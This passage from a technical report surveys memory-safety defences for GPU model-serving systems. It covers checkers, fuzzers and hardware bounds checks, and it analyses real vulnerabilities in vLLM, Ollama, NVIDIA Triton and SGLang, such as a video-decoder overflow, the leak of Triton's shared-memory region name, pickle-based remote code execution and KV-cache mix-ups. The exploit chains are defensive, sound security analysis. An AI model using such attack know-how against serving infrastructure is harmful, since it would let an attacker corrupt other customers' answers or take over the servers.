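|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Programs take turns on the whole GPU | Memory chips, caches and the driver |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | GPU kernels from several programs run at the same time | Memory chips, caches, the driver and some crashes |
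| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | The hardware splits into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors, cache and memory | The driver and the card itself |

On GPUs older than Volta, MPS put all programs into one address space. Newer GPUs give each program its own, but a serious fault in one program can still stop the others, so MPS suits programs that belong to the same customer. MIG gives the strongest separation. It should also make it harder for a co-tenant to hammer rows next to another customer's data, because each MIG partition has its own path to memory. Only some GPUs support MIG, and the RTX A6000, which was used in most of the Rowhammer experiments, does not.

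None of these modes protects a model server from bugs in its own GPU kernels. Address randomisation makes such bugs harder to exploit, though Guo and colleagues found gaps in it.

The GPU's own checks are also coarse. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, placed two 64-byte buffers 512 bytes apart on an NVIDIA GPU and wrote past the end of the first. A write just past the end landed in unused padding, but one 512 bytes from the start of the first buffer changed the second without raising an error. The GPU stopped the program only when a write crossed a 2 MB boundary.

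### Read-only weights

A model server normally writes its weights once and then only reads them, so it could make them read-only after loading. Guo and colleagues tested the read-only bit and showed that the hardware can enforce this.

GPU kernels can't write to CUDA's constant memory, but it holds only 64 KB, far too little for a large model's weights. CUDA's low-level functions for mapping GPU memory also list a read-only setting. The usual allocation function doesn't offer it, so a serving engine would have to map the weights through the low-level functions. An operator should test that this setting blocks writes on their GPU and driver.

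In Kissner's example, an oversized image overwrites a vision model's weights. A working read-only mapping would prevent this, and would also stop injected GPU code from changing the weights with ordinary writes. The KV cache would still be exposed because GPU kernels have to write to it. Return addresses and intermediate results would also remain exposed.

Mapping the weights as read-only wouldn't stop Rowhammer, which flips bits without writing to them. An attacker who controls the page tables could clear the read-only bit, and one who takes over the host program could ask the driver to make the weights writable again. The host program must also avoid keeping a second, writable mapping of the same memory.

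### What NVIDIA's memory checker misses

Compute Sanitizer is NVIDIA's tool for finding memory errors in GPU programs. It inserts checks into the compiled GPU code, so testers don't need the source. Its memcheck tool tracks which memory the program has allocated and reports any access outside it.

Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error, to measure what the memory checker memcheck misses (*Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*). Where possible, they first ran each test without a checker to confirm that the error had a visible effect, such as changing a value they had planted in memory. Five tests involve data races, in which threads access the same data without coordinating. Of the other 144, memcheck caught 18, or 12.5%. The results were identical on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200.

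| Error | Tests | Caught by memcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds in global memory, including host memory mapped for the GPU | 34 | 10 |
| Out of bounds in local memory | 30 | 2 |
| Out of bounds in shared memory | 26 | 2 |
| Out of bounds in constant memory (reads only) | 6 | 0 |
| From one kind of memory into another | 12 | 0 |
| Use of freed, expired or uninitialised memory, and invalid frees | 36 | 4 |

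Most of the misses happen when an out-of-bounds access lands in another valid buffer. Suppose buffers A, B and C sit side by side in global memory. Memcheck reports an overflow from A into B's space only if the program has freed B. It also misses a write that jumps straight from A to C.

Similarly, the checker can detect a program using a buffer it has just freed, but not after another buffer has been allocated at the same address. It also can't detect an overflow from one field of an object into the next. It did better with memory that GPU kernels allocate themselves, where it caught every overflow that ran continuously past the end of a buffer, even when the adjacent buffer was still allocated.

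Memcheck's detection rate on real bugs may differ from 12.5%, because Singh and colleagues chose the tests to cover many kinds of error without weighting them by how often each occurs. For example, 38 of the 144 tests involve local memory, but NVIDIA researchers found no use of it in 28 GPU kernels taken from real applications. Still, the errors memcheck misses include some of the most useful to an attacker, such as an overflow into a neighbouring buffer of weights.

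Compute Sanitizer has other checkers that cover some of the gaps. One caught the errors in all four tests that read uninitialised memory. When set to report CUDA function errors, memcheck caught 10 of 11 invalid or repeated frees. The race checker found both races in shared memory but none of the three in global memory. Even if none of these results overlap, the tools together caught at most 34 of the 149 errors.

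Memcheck also misses overflows between tensors that a framework has pooled in one large allocation. PyTorch has a debugging setting that turns off pooling to make these overflows easier to detect. Compute Sanitizer is too slow for a live server. *Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of about 72 times.

### Fuzzers

A checker can report an error only if an input triggers it, so fuzzers generate many unusual inputs, run the program on each one, and look for failures.

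GPU-Fuzz, which found the 13 framework bugs described earlier, tests one operation at a time. Li and colleagues wrote 45 formulas that describe valid settings for 13 types of operation. The formulas specify, for example, how a convolution's stride and padding determine its output size. Writing them took two people about a month. A solver then finds combinations of settings that satisfy the formulas, and GPU-Fuzz repeatedly excludes values it has already tried so that the solver finds new ones.

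Five of the 13 bugs corrupted or misread memory without causing a crash. GPU-Fuzz relies on Compute Sanitizer to detect such errors, so it misses any that Compute Sanitizer misses. It wouldn't find a bug that appears only when several operations run together.

NVIDIA's cuFuzz tests whole programs rather than individual GPU kernels. In *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) argue that testing a kernel alone produces false alarms. For example, a kernel may fail when given a negative length, even though the host program always rejects negative lengths. cuFuzz changes the program's inputs, records which parts of the CPU and GPU code run, and keeps the inputs that reach new code. It runs the checkers in separate processes because they can't work alongside the software that records GPU activity.

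cuFuzz found 43 new bugs in 14 programs, including 19 in commercial libraries. Developers had fixed 40 of the bugs by the time the paper appeared. The bugs include memory errors on both the CPU and the GPU, reads of uninitialised data, and data races.

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis also compared the two approaches on nine open-source programs. Testing GPU kernels separately found 6 of the 14 known GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms. Testing whole programs found all 14, plus 10 bugs in host code, with no false alarms. However, cuFuzz can try 67% fewer inputs when it records GPU activity, so finding some bugs may require very long test runs.

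A separate tool with almost the same name, CuFuzz, comes from Georgia Tech and Intel Labs. It translates GPU programs into CPU programs so that they can be tested without a GPU and checked with AddressSanitizer, a mature memory checker for CPUs. Running only a representative part of the threads made tests about 32 times as fast on average.

*CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports 122 security vulnerabilities in widely used benchmark programs, but 67 are hangs, 40 are crashes in host code, and only 15 are crashes in GPU kernels. CuFuzz needs source code, so it can't test closed libraries. It also runs threads from the same block one after another, which can hide races that would occur on a GPU.

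### Checks on existing GPUs

A checker can catch an overflow into an adjacent buffer that is still allocated only if it knows which buffer the pointer came from. Suppose one buffer occupies bytes 4,096 to 5,119 and another starts at 5,120. Writing to byte 5,120 is valid through a pointer to the second buffer but not through a pointer to the first.

*cuCatch* (2023) presents a debugging tool from NVIDIA that makes this distinction. The compiler traces each memory access back to the pointer it started from. When the GPU kernel starts, added code looks up the size and position of that pointer's buffer. It then checks every access against those bounds, no matter how much arithmetic the program has done on the pointer.

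The cuCatch paper reports an average slowdown of 19%. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which extends cuCatch, later reported a slowdown of nearly 36% for cuCatch on a different set of programs. cuCatch also stores 4 bytes of checking data for every 32 bytes of memory, which adds 12.5%. For 50 GB of weights, that is 6.25 GB that could otherwise hold KV cache. cuCatch can't add checks to precompiled libraries, and it doesn't protect memory that GPU kernels allocate for themselves.

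CuSafe, a newer tool, needs much less memory. It combines tags in the pointers with bounds stored alongside each buffer. In *CuSafe*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues report an average slowdown of 13% and a 0.3% increase in memory use across 44 programs, including the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. If each request takes 13% longer, an operator with 100 fully used GPUs would need about 113 to handle the same traffic.

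The *CuSafe* project page claims 100% accuracy and shows the tool catching an out-of-bounds access on an RTX 5090, but the security tests used only 33 programs. Singh and colleagues point out that this test set doesn't systematically cover several kinds of error, including accesses that cross from one kind of memory to another. They ran GMSBench only on Compute Sanitizer, so the results don't allow a direct comparison with CuSafe. CuSafe is still the most promising of these tools for a live server, because it runs on existing GPUs and its speed tests included language models.

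An operator who uses run-time checks also has to decide what the server does when a check detects an error. Stopping the GPU program prevents further damage but can interrupt other customers' requests. An attacker who finds a bug could then use it to take the service down repeatedly, though not to change the model.

### Checks in future hardware

Researchers have proposed GPUs that check memory accesses in hardware. No GPU on the market uses these designs, so their speed figures are estimates from simulations.

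GPUShield, a 2022 design by Lee and colleagues, gives each buffer a random number and stores the encrypted number in the unused upper bits of the pointer. The hardware uses the number to look up the buffer's bounds in a table. To save time, it checks the lowest and highest addresses that a group of threads accesses instead of checking each thread. The Let-Me-In comparison lists GPUShield's slowdown as 0.8%.

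GPUShield works best when a GPU kernel uses few buffers. With 57-bit addresses, a 64-bit pointer has seven spare bits, enough to number 128 buffers. Ibn Ziad and colleagues found that 5 of the 28 GPU kernels they studied used more than 128. GPUShield also doesn't check whether a program has already freed a buffer.

Let-Me-In makes every buffer's size a power of two, starts the buffer at a multiple of that size, and records the size in the pointer. The hardware can then work out the buffer's limits from the pointer alone, without a table. For example, a 1,000-byte buffer would get 1,024 bytes and could occupy bytes 5,120 to 6,143. If a program moved the pointer to 6,144, it would be outside the buffer, and the hardware would mark it as invalid.

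The reported slowdown is only 0.2%, but rounding buffer sizes up to a power of two can waste memory. The paper argues that GPU buffers usually have suitable sizes already, though those in language models don't always. For example, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model uses 5,120 numbers per token in each layer. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix with two bytes per weight takes 52.4 MB, and the next power of two is 67.1 MB, or 28% more. Pooling buffers could reduce this waste, but the hardware would then check only the limits of the whole pool.

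GPUArmor keeps a compact record of every buffer and adds a small cache for the records in current use. The cache needs only eight entries, because none of the 28 GPU kernels used eight or more buffers at once. Each buffer also gets a random tag, and the hardware compares it with the tag in the pointer to catch attempts to use freed memory. With 126 possible tags, the chance of missing a mismatch is

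1 ÷ 126 ≈ 0.8%

An attacker who kept trying could eventually get a matching tag, but would raise an error almost every time before that.

The GPUArmor figures come from NVIDIA's simulator of an A100-class chip. The preprint of *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 2.3%, but the 2026 version reports 8%. Another mode, which doesn't require recompiling programs, slows them by 2.2% but gives weaker protection against writes into live buffers. The 28 GPU kernels tested came from scientific computing, graphics and 5G decoding, so the results don't show how much GPUArmor would slow down a language model.

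| Design | Needs new hardware | Average slowdown | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | No | About 72 times | Writes into live buffers |
| cuCatch | No | 19% to nearly 36% | Precompiled libraries, memory allocated by GPU kernels |
| CuSafe | No | 13% | Coverage outside its 33 security tests not established |
| GPUShield | Yes | 0.8% (simulated) | Freed memory, programs with many buffers |
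| Let-Me-In | Yes | 0.2% (simulated) | Some uses of freed memory |
| GPUArmor | Yes | 8% (simulated) | Overflows between fields of an object or inside a pool |

According to the GPUArmor preprint, earlier GPU tools also miss overflows between the fields of a single object. On CPUs, these make up about 1% of observed errors. GPUArmor could check individual tensors within a pool if the pool's software provided the start and end of each one, but the prototype doesn't do this.

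Bounds checks can't prevent Rowhammer, and Rowhammer could weaken some of them. Ibn Ziad and colleagues describe another design, IMT, which saves memory by storing tags in the ECC check bits. They warn that an attacker could flip bits to get past its tag check.

### Checking jumps and returns

If other defenses miss a memory error, a tool can still try to stop an attacker from using it to take control of the program. *WarpGuard* protects GPU code with control-flow integrity, which allows a program to jump only to destinations its code permits. It works on compiled code and doesn't need the source.

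When a function call starts, WarpGuard saves the correct return address with a code computed from a secret key. It compares this record with the actual return address just before the function returns, and stops the GPU kernel if they differ. For jumps that take their destination from a table or variable, WarpGuard works out the allowed destinations when the program loads and rejects any others.

An analysis of 77 compiled GPU programs and libraries found 51,621 points where control flow could change. Most are ordinary jumps with fixed destinations, which need no check. The code contained 1,343 returns and 160 jumps with variable destinations. WarpGuard could build 154 lists of allowed destinations, but there was too little information for another 15 entries. These add up to 169 rather than 160 because some entries group or divide the jumps differently.

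WarpGuard stopped every test attack at the points it protected, including one based on the return-address attack by Guo and colleagues. But 45 lists contained more than one destination. WarpGuard allows any destination on the list, so an attacker can still replace the correct one with another.

The version of WarpGuard with the widest coverage made programs that ran for at least 50 milliseconds take about nine to ten times as long. Nearly all of the extra time came from the software that inserts the checks, and each part of the check itself added less than 1.3%. A faster version patches the code in advance, but only for reviewed programs on one type of GPU. It could protect points in 17 of 59 selected programs. For now, WarpGuard is too slow or too limited for a general-purpose model server.

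WarpGuard assumes that the attacker can't change the GPU code, but as long as code pages are writable, an attacker who can write anywhere in the program's memory might overwrite the checks. Current GPUs also have no special place to hide WarpGuard's secret key from a GPU kernel that can read arbitrary memory. WarpGuard can't detect changes to weights or cached data, because such changes don't redirect the program.

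The same study searched third-party programs for returns that an attacker could redirect. Some programs stored return addresses in writable memory, but the search found no address that an attacker could reach and exploit.

### Safer programming languages

A memory-safe language prevents many errors before a GPU kernel runs. Rust, for example, checks array positions and restricts how long a program can keep using a piece of data. Code that follows these rules can't overflow a buffer or use freed memory. But GPU programs often need direct access to memory, and Rust allows this in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler enforces fewer rules.

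Higher-level languages can also reduce mistakes without being fully memory-safe. Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, handles much of the work of dividing a calculation among threads. But the programmer still calculates memory addresses and supplies a mask that marks which ones are valid, so a wrong mask can cause an out-of-bounds write.

The GPU-Fuzz results show the limits of making only the top layer safe. Python protects ordinary programs from buffer overflows, but calls from Python triggered all 13 bugs. The faults were in lower layers, including CUDA code and calls to NVIDIA's cuDNN library. One came from PyTorch's own compiler, where a number too large for its type produced invalid settings for a GPU kernel. Another safe language would inherit these faults if it used the same libraries and compiler.

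Rewriting a model's GPU kernels also wouldn't fix the 19 bugs cuFuzz found in closed libraries, or the driver bugs behind GPUBreach. It wouldn't fix logic errors either, such as a serving engine using the wrong KV-cache block.

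## Memory faults in model-serving software

Most of a serving engine's code runs on the host, where it decodes images, reads model files and passes messages between processes. Flaws in this code have let remote users write to a server's memory or run commands on the machine. In other faults, the engine mixes up data from different requests without any stray write, and one customer's traffic changes another's answer.

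Many of the flaws researchers report in these programs are less serious. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists 37 vLLM advisories for 2026, and about half of them concern crashes or exhausted resources, which interrupt the service but don't alter anyone's answers. The more serious flaws usually have a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

### Decoding images and videos

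A vision model works on pixels, so the server must decode any compressed image or video a user sends. vLLM passes videos to OpenCV, an image-processing library with its own copy of the FFmpeg media decoder. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) contains vLLM's advisory for CVE-2026-22778, which combines a write error in that decoder with a leak through vLLM's error messages.

A malformed video could make the decoder write a full-size layer of the picture into a buffer sized for a layer a quarter as large. The other three quarters of the data overwrote the host memory after the buffer. If that memory held function pointers, an attacker could redirect the program to other code.

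The attacker also has to know where that code is, which address randomisation is meant to hide. But when a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's full error message, which included a memory address. The advisory estimates that this reduced the search from about 4 billion guesses to about eight. If each wrong guess crashed the server and it restarted with a new layout, the attacker would need about eight attempts on average. An operator who watched for repeated crashes might notice the attack before it succeeded.

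The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers that offer a video model. vLLM requires no login by default, and according to the advisory, one route could process the video before checking the user's key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical and lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so affected operators have to update.

vLLM's API server process decodes the media, and it also handles the text of every user's prompts and answers. An attacker who ran commands there could rewrite answers on their way to customers while the weights stayed intact.

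vLLM's developers removed memory addresses from error messages at four points in the code. A later advisory in the GitLab list reports that newer parts of the server, including its Anthropic-compatible interface, still returned them. An address can't corrupt memory by itself, but it would help an attacker exploit the next overflow.

Decoding video in a separate process would limit the damage from such an overflow, because that process would need no access to the network, the model files or other users' requests. An attacker who took it over could still return false pixels for their own video, but would need another flaw to reach the rest of the server. The process should exit after one request, because otherwise the attacker could remain in it until the next user's video arrived. Starting a process for each request and copying the frames out of it would add some delay.

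### Embeddings supplied by users

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. vLLM also lets customers send embeddings directly, as a saved PyTorch tensor. CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in how vLLM loaded these tensors.

PyTorch can store a tensor in sparse form, which lists only the non-zero values and their positions. To use it, vLLM converts it to dense form, with every value in its place. Suppose a tensor has four rows and four columns, numbered from zero. A value in row 2, column 3 belongs at position

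2 × 4 + 3 = 11

in a buffer of 16 numbers. If the file gives the row as 100, the position becomes 403, far outside the buffer. Unless something checks the row number first, the program writes there.

PyTorch has a check for invalid tensors, but version 2.8.0 turned it off by default, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025). vLLM 0.10.2 and later loaded users' tensors without adding their own check, so a malicious tensor could crash the server and perhaps run code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw important because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) gives vLLM 0.11.1 as the first fixed version and listed no known exploitation four days after the advisory came out.

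The protection that vLLM's developers added turns on PyTorch's check while vLLM loads a tensor, then restores the earlier setting. But that setting applies to the whole process. According to another advisory in the GitLab list, when the server loads two tensors at once, the first load to finish can turn the check off while the second still needs it. Tests that load one tensor at a time would not reveal this fault.

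A stricter design would accept only dense tensors of the expected shape and number type. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 5,120 numbers per token, the tensor would need exactly 100 rows and 5,120 columns. Customers would lose little by giving up sparse tensors, since few values in a real embedding are zero. The shape check matters even without sparse tensors, because in another case from 2025, users could crash vLLM by sending image embeddings with the right number of dimensions but the wrong size.

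### Reading model files

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, lets clients create a model by uploading a GGUF file. The file's header gives the position and size of each tensor. In CVE-2026-7482, Ollama used these numbers without checking them against the file's length.

When Ollama quantized a model whose header described a tensor extending past the end of the file, it read past the end of its buffer and treated other data in memory as weights. For example, the header of a 1,000,000-byte file might describe a 200,000-byte tensor that starts at byte 900,000 and so would end at byte 1,100,000.

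Ollama is written in Go, a memory-safe language, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36799 · Ollama · Ollama* (2026) traces the flaw to Go's "unsafe" package, which skips the usual bounds checks. The exposed memory could include environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and access keys. The severity rating therefore lists a high risk to confidentiality and none to integrity, although an attacker with the right key might be able to replace the model.

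Researchers at the security company Cyera found the flaw. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama 0.17.1 fixes it in two places. The loader checks that each tensor's position plus its size doesn't exceed the file's length, and the quantizer checks the length again before reading. Code that makes this comparison also has to handle very large numbers, because the sum can overflow and come out small enough to pass.

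A loader that writes to a wrong position without checking it can corrupt memory. The embeddings flaw in vLLM is an example, although the malicious tensor came in a request rather than a weight file. vLLM loaded the tensor with `torch.load()`, which many programs also use for weight files. A malformed sparse tensor in a weight file could pose a similar risk to any program that loads the tensor without validating it and then converts it to dense form.

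Size errors can also damage a model without any write to the wrong address. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-53923* describes a vLLM bug that truncated large tensor dimensions, so the GPU kernel that unpacks GGUF weights stopped early. The rest of the output buffer kept whatever had been in GPU memory before. Mondoo treats this mainly as a leak of other users' data, but the model would also calculate with the leftover bytes in place of weights.

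Some model files contain code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save PyTorch models, can make Python call functions while loading the data. A format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout, removes that risk. The loader still has to check the description, as the Ollama case shows.

Code can also come from the files that accompany a model's weights. A model's configuration can point to Python code in an online repository, which vLLM should run only if a setting allows it. In 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed that one configuration class ran such code even with the setting off. According to a 2026 advisory, vLLM could also fetch some of the code, weights or image processors from a repository's current version when operators had pinned the model to a version they had reviewed. Signed model files would help only if the signature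 covered every file that the engine loads.

### A private memory region with a leaked name

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server can run models from many frameworks. Its Python backend has a part written in C++ and a separate process that runs the model's Python code. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region of host memory that both can open by name. In Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, security researchers describe how a remote user could gain access to this region:

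1. The user sends a very large request that causes an error. Triton's reply includes the full name of the private region.
2. The user registers that name through a feature meant for clients who want to pass large inputs and outputs through shared memory of their own. Triton doesn't check who owns the region.
3. The user sends ordinary inference requests that use the private region for input or output, and so reads and writes the backend's internal data.

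Triton makes these writes inside a valid region, through a documented feature, so they aren't buffer overflows and a bounds checker would not flag them. The secrecy of the region's name had protected it, but the error message revealed the name.

The region also holds pointers and control messages, and changing them could give an attacker full control of the server. Wiz described several ways to do this but withheld the details, and called remote code execution a potential result. An attacker who can write to the messages between the two processes might also change a model's answers without running any code, although Wiz didn't demonstrate this.

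Rating the flaws one at a time can make such a chain look less dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives the name leak a high severity score but lists no effect on integrity.

Wiz reported the Triton vulnerability chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix in version 25.07 on 4 August. The same update fixed 14 other vulnerabilities, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* advises operators to let only authorised users access the shared-memory and logging features.

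A server that offers shared memory to clients should keep a list of the regions they may use and reject requests that name any other region. Operating systems also let processes share memory without a name by passing a handle directly, in which case the backend would have no name to leak.

### Messages that run code

A serving engine's processes also send each other messages, often with a library called ZeroMQ. Several engines used a ZeroMQ function that passes each incoming message to pickle. Anyone who could connect to the receiving process could therefore make it run code of their choice by sending a message.

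In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on Meta's models. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how developers copied the code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The affected projects include vLLM, SGLang and software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft (The Hacker News, 2025). Each project had its own copy of the code, so fixing one did not fix the others. Cyberwarzone lists separate CVE numbers for Meta's code, vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM in version 0.18.2, and Modular also published a fix.

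This flaw needs no memory corruption, because pickle is working as designed. The result can still be worse than an overflow, since the attacker doesn't have to defeat address randomisation or know what lies next to a buffer. Code that runs in a worker process can directly change the weights, the KV cache and the outputs.

A server's exposure depends on who can reach the port. Operators normally keep these channels on a private network, so an outside customer would need another way to reach them. But a server split across several machines has to accept messages over the network, so one compromised machine could take over the rest.

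Authenticated channels would keep out anyone without the right key, but not a compromised worker, which has a valid one. The safer fix is a message format that carries only data, with a check on the type and length of every field. Engines could add authentication as a second layer, since an attacker can do harm even with well-formed messages.

### Testing requests that overlap

The flaws above all come from malformed input or an unprotected channel, whereas GRIEF, the tool that sends overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang, looks for failures that valid requests can cause. By July 2026, the number of vulnerabilities found with it had risen to 16, according to Brachfeld, and four had CVE numbers. The number confirmed by developers was still 10.

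An engine runs many requests together in a batch, which changes as requests arrive, finish or drop out. GRIEF uses a whole schedule of requests as its test input. It shifts the timing of requests, adds or cancels some, and combines parts of different schedules. Each schedule also records which requests must have identical text, so GRIEF can compare their answers. It checks for timeouts, slow replies, odd answers and unusual events in the KV cache, then reruns any suspicious schedule.

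A changed answer doesn't prove that the engine mixed up data. GPU arithmetic rounds its results, and the engine may add numbers in a different order when the batch changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may follow a different path. GRIEF therefore finds the first token that differs and compares the two candidates using their probabilities in the repeated run:

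Δ = ln(probability of the new token) − ln(probability of the old token)

GRIEF would treat the difference between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 as rounding, because Δ is about 0.05, but it would report probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001 as a likely bug, because Δ is about 6.8.

The table in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, from May 2026, accounts for 13 findings, although the text gives 15:

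| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or shared state | 7 | 7 | One request changes the answer to another |
| Slowdown | 4 | 2 | One client stalls everyone else |
| Crash | 2 | 1 | Valid requests stop the server when they arrive together |

The slowdown and crash cases mainly concern availability. In one vLLM test, eight clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. When another client repeatedly sent one type of valid request, the eight clients received a first token for only 16 requests in 47 minutes. The server reported no errors, and service returned to normal as soon as that client stopped.

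A bookkeeping error caused the SGLang crash. SGLang can serve several customized versions of a model at once by adding small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters. Under a certain mix of requests, the scheduler's record of the active adapters no longer matched the adapters in memory. An internal check detected the mismatch and shut the server down. Without that check, SGLang might have answered some requests with the wrong adapter.

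vLLM had a similar problem with images. Two of its processes keep matching records of which images are in the cache. If the server rejected a request partway through, one record changed and the other didn't, and a later request for the same image could trigger an internal check in the engine. Again, the check turned a possible wrong answer into an error.

### A disputed case of corrupted answers

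The GRIEF team examined one of the seven state-corruption findings more closely, using arithmetic problems and the Qwen3-8B model. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request meant to trigger the bug.

In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her own mother. The model gave the correct total, 87, in all ten runs when the problem was processed alone, but it left out the first 24 and answered 63 every time when the trigger request was processed alongside it. The reply was fluent and well formatted, so a customer would probably have blamed the model.

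The paper attributes this to data from another request in the KV cache and lists the fault as CVE-2026-7141. Zyz3366 (2026), who reported it, made the stronger claim in *Submit #801297* that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another user's response.

By August 2026, GCVE (2026) had marked the vulnerability as disputed and noted that the proposed patch hadn't fixed the problem. It quotes a third party who suggests that ordinary rounding could explain the changed answers instead, because vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive.

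Some of the GRIEF results fit the rounding explanation well. When the team replaced the trigger request's text with two unrelated texts, the victim's wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit. If data from the trigger request had entered the victim's cache, different text would probably have produced different errors. In the outfits example, the two answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2". A tiny rounding difference could easily change which of two equivalent phrases the model picks.

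Answers stayed the same when the victim request ran alongside a normal request, which is evidence against rounding as the cause. But the trigger request may have produced a different batch shape, and so different rounding. The arithmetic tests also counted an answer as corrupted when its final result changed, which rounding can cause too.

vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how it groups requests. Repeating the experiment with that setting on would be a good test. If the wrong answers disappeared, rounding would be the likely cause, and if they remained, the engine would still have a bug to find.

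Until someone settles this, the figure of 10 confirmed vulnerabilities is less certain than it looks, because the paper counts findings with CVE numbers as confirmed. This experiment also doesn't support Brachfeld's report that a private prompt appeared in another user's session, since the GRIEF team found no direct leak of text.

The evidence that engines can mix up requests is firmer. The bug that Cheong and colleagues reproduced in *KVGuard* overwrote a specific entry in a shared block, and they could trace the wrong word to the overwritten entry. The GitLab list also includes a vLLM bug in which an integer overflow in a GPU kernel could give the last request in a batch some or all of the first user's result.

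Clearing each KV-cache block before reuse would remove one source of contamination. For the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, a block of 16 tokens takes

16 × 800 KB = 12.8 MB

At a memory bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second, clearing the block would take about 13 microseconds. A request that read the block too early would then read zeros instead of another customer's data. The request's answer might still be wrong, and clearing wouldn't help if the engine wrote to a block that another request was using. The engine could catch that error by checking its record of which requests hold each block before every write.

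### Finding the right cached data

Engines save work by storing results under a key and reusing them. In prefix caching, a block's key must depend on its tokens and everything before them, because earlier text affects the stored vectors. The key must also cover any image or adapter the request used. If it leaves something out, a request can receive data computed from different input, even though every memory access is valid.

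A 2026 advisory in the GitLab list describes a fault in how vLLM ran models that score how well documents match a query. vLLM cached the query under an ID that the caller could choose. If a second user sent a request with the same ID at the same time, their query replaced the first user's, and the engine scored the first user's documents against the wrong query. In a search system, this could change which documents a person sees. Having the server generate the ID would prevent the fault.

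Other keys come from a hash, a short number computed from the data. Two different inputs can have the same hash, which is called a collision. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) concerns the hash function in an SGLang cache. According to the AI-written summary in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-10775*, SGLang kept only 8 bytes of the SHA-256 hash, and a proposed fix would keep 16.

An 8-byte hash has 2^64 possible values. Someone hashing random inputs can expect to find two that collide after roughly 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which would take about four seconds at a billion attempts per second. With a 16-byte hash, it would take about 2^64 attempts, or 585 years at the same speed.

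However, the attacker doesn't choose what the victim sends, and matching a particular input the victim has already sent would take about 2^64 attempts even with the 8-byte hash. It is easier to prepare two colliding images, publish one, and send the other to the server first. If someone later submitted the published image, the engine might use the data it had cached for the attacker's image instead. OSV rates the flaw as very low in severity and classifies it as a denial of service that requires local access, so this attack remains a theoretical concern.

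The proposed fix also adds each tensor's shape and data type to the hash. The same six numbers can form a tensor with two rows and three columns or one with three rows and two columns. If the hash covers only the numbers, both tensors get the same key, even without an attacker.

vLLM also accepts a "cache salt", an extra value that becomes part of the key. Customers with different salts can't share cached blocks. The main purpose is privacy, because a fast response can reveal that someone else has already sent the same text. Salts should also help integrity, since a corrupted prefix block could then reach only the requests with the same salt. The cost is that the engine has to store and compute common text separately for each customer.

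The salt has to stay with a request from start to finish. On one vLLM route, when a model used a tool, vLLM cached the first turn with the salt but later turns without it, so the later turns went into the cache shared by all customers. The salt also needs to be validated like any other input. vLLM accepted any non-empty text, but the caching library LMCache had stricter rules, and a salt that broke them could crash the engine.

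### Sending cached data between machines

Large services often split a request among machines. One group processes the prompt and another generates the answer, so the KV cache has to move between them. The receiving machine can check that the data has the right size and number type, but it can't verify that the vectors are correct without repeating the computation.

vLLM allows a similar division for images. One server prepares the image, and another accepts the prepared data and generates the answer. The second server was supposed to receive this data from the first, but another advisory in the GitLab list warns that it accepted the same data from any caller. A caller could supply the image's numbers, its hash and its position in the prompt, and the server treated them as the work of the trusted preparation step. If the engine stored false image data under the hash of a real image, later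 requests with the real image could receive the false data.

To prevent this, the preparation server could attach an authentication code computed from a secret key. The code would have to cover the data, its hash and the ID of the request, so that nobody could attach valid data to a different request. The same approach would work for KV-cache blocks.

An authentication code shows that the data came from a machine with the key and didn't change on the way, but not that the data was correct when it was sent. If the first machine had overwritten a block before sending it, the second would receive an authenticated copy of the damaged block. A checksum made as soon as the first machine finished the block, and checked again just before sending, would catch a later overwrite, but not a value that the GPU had computed incorrectly.

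## Confidential computing and remote attestation

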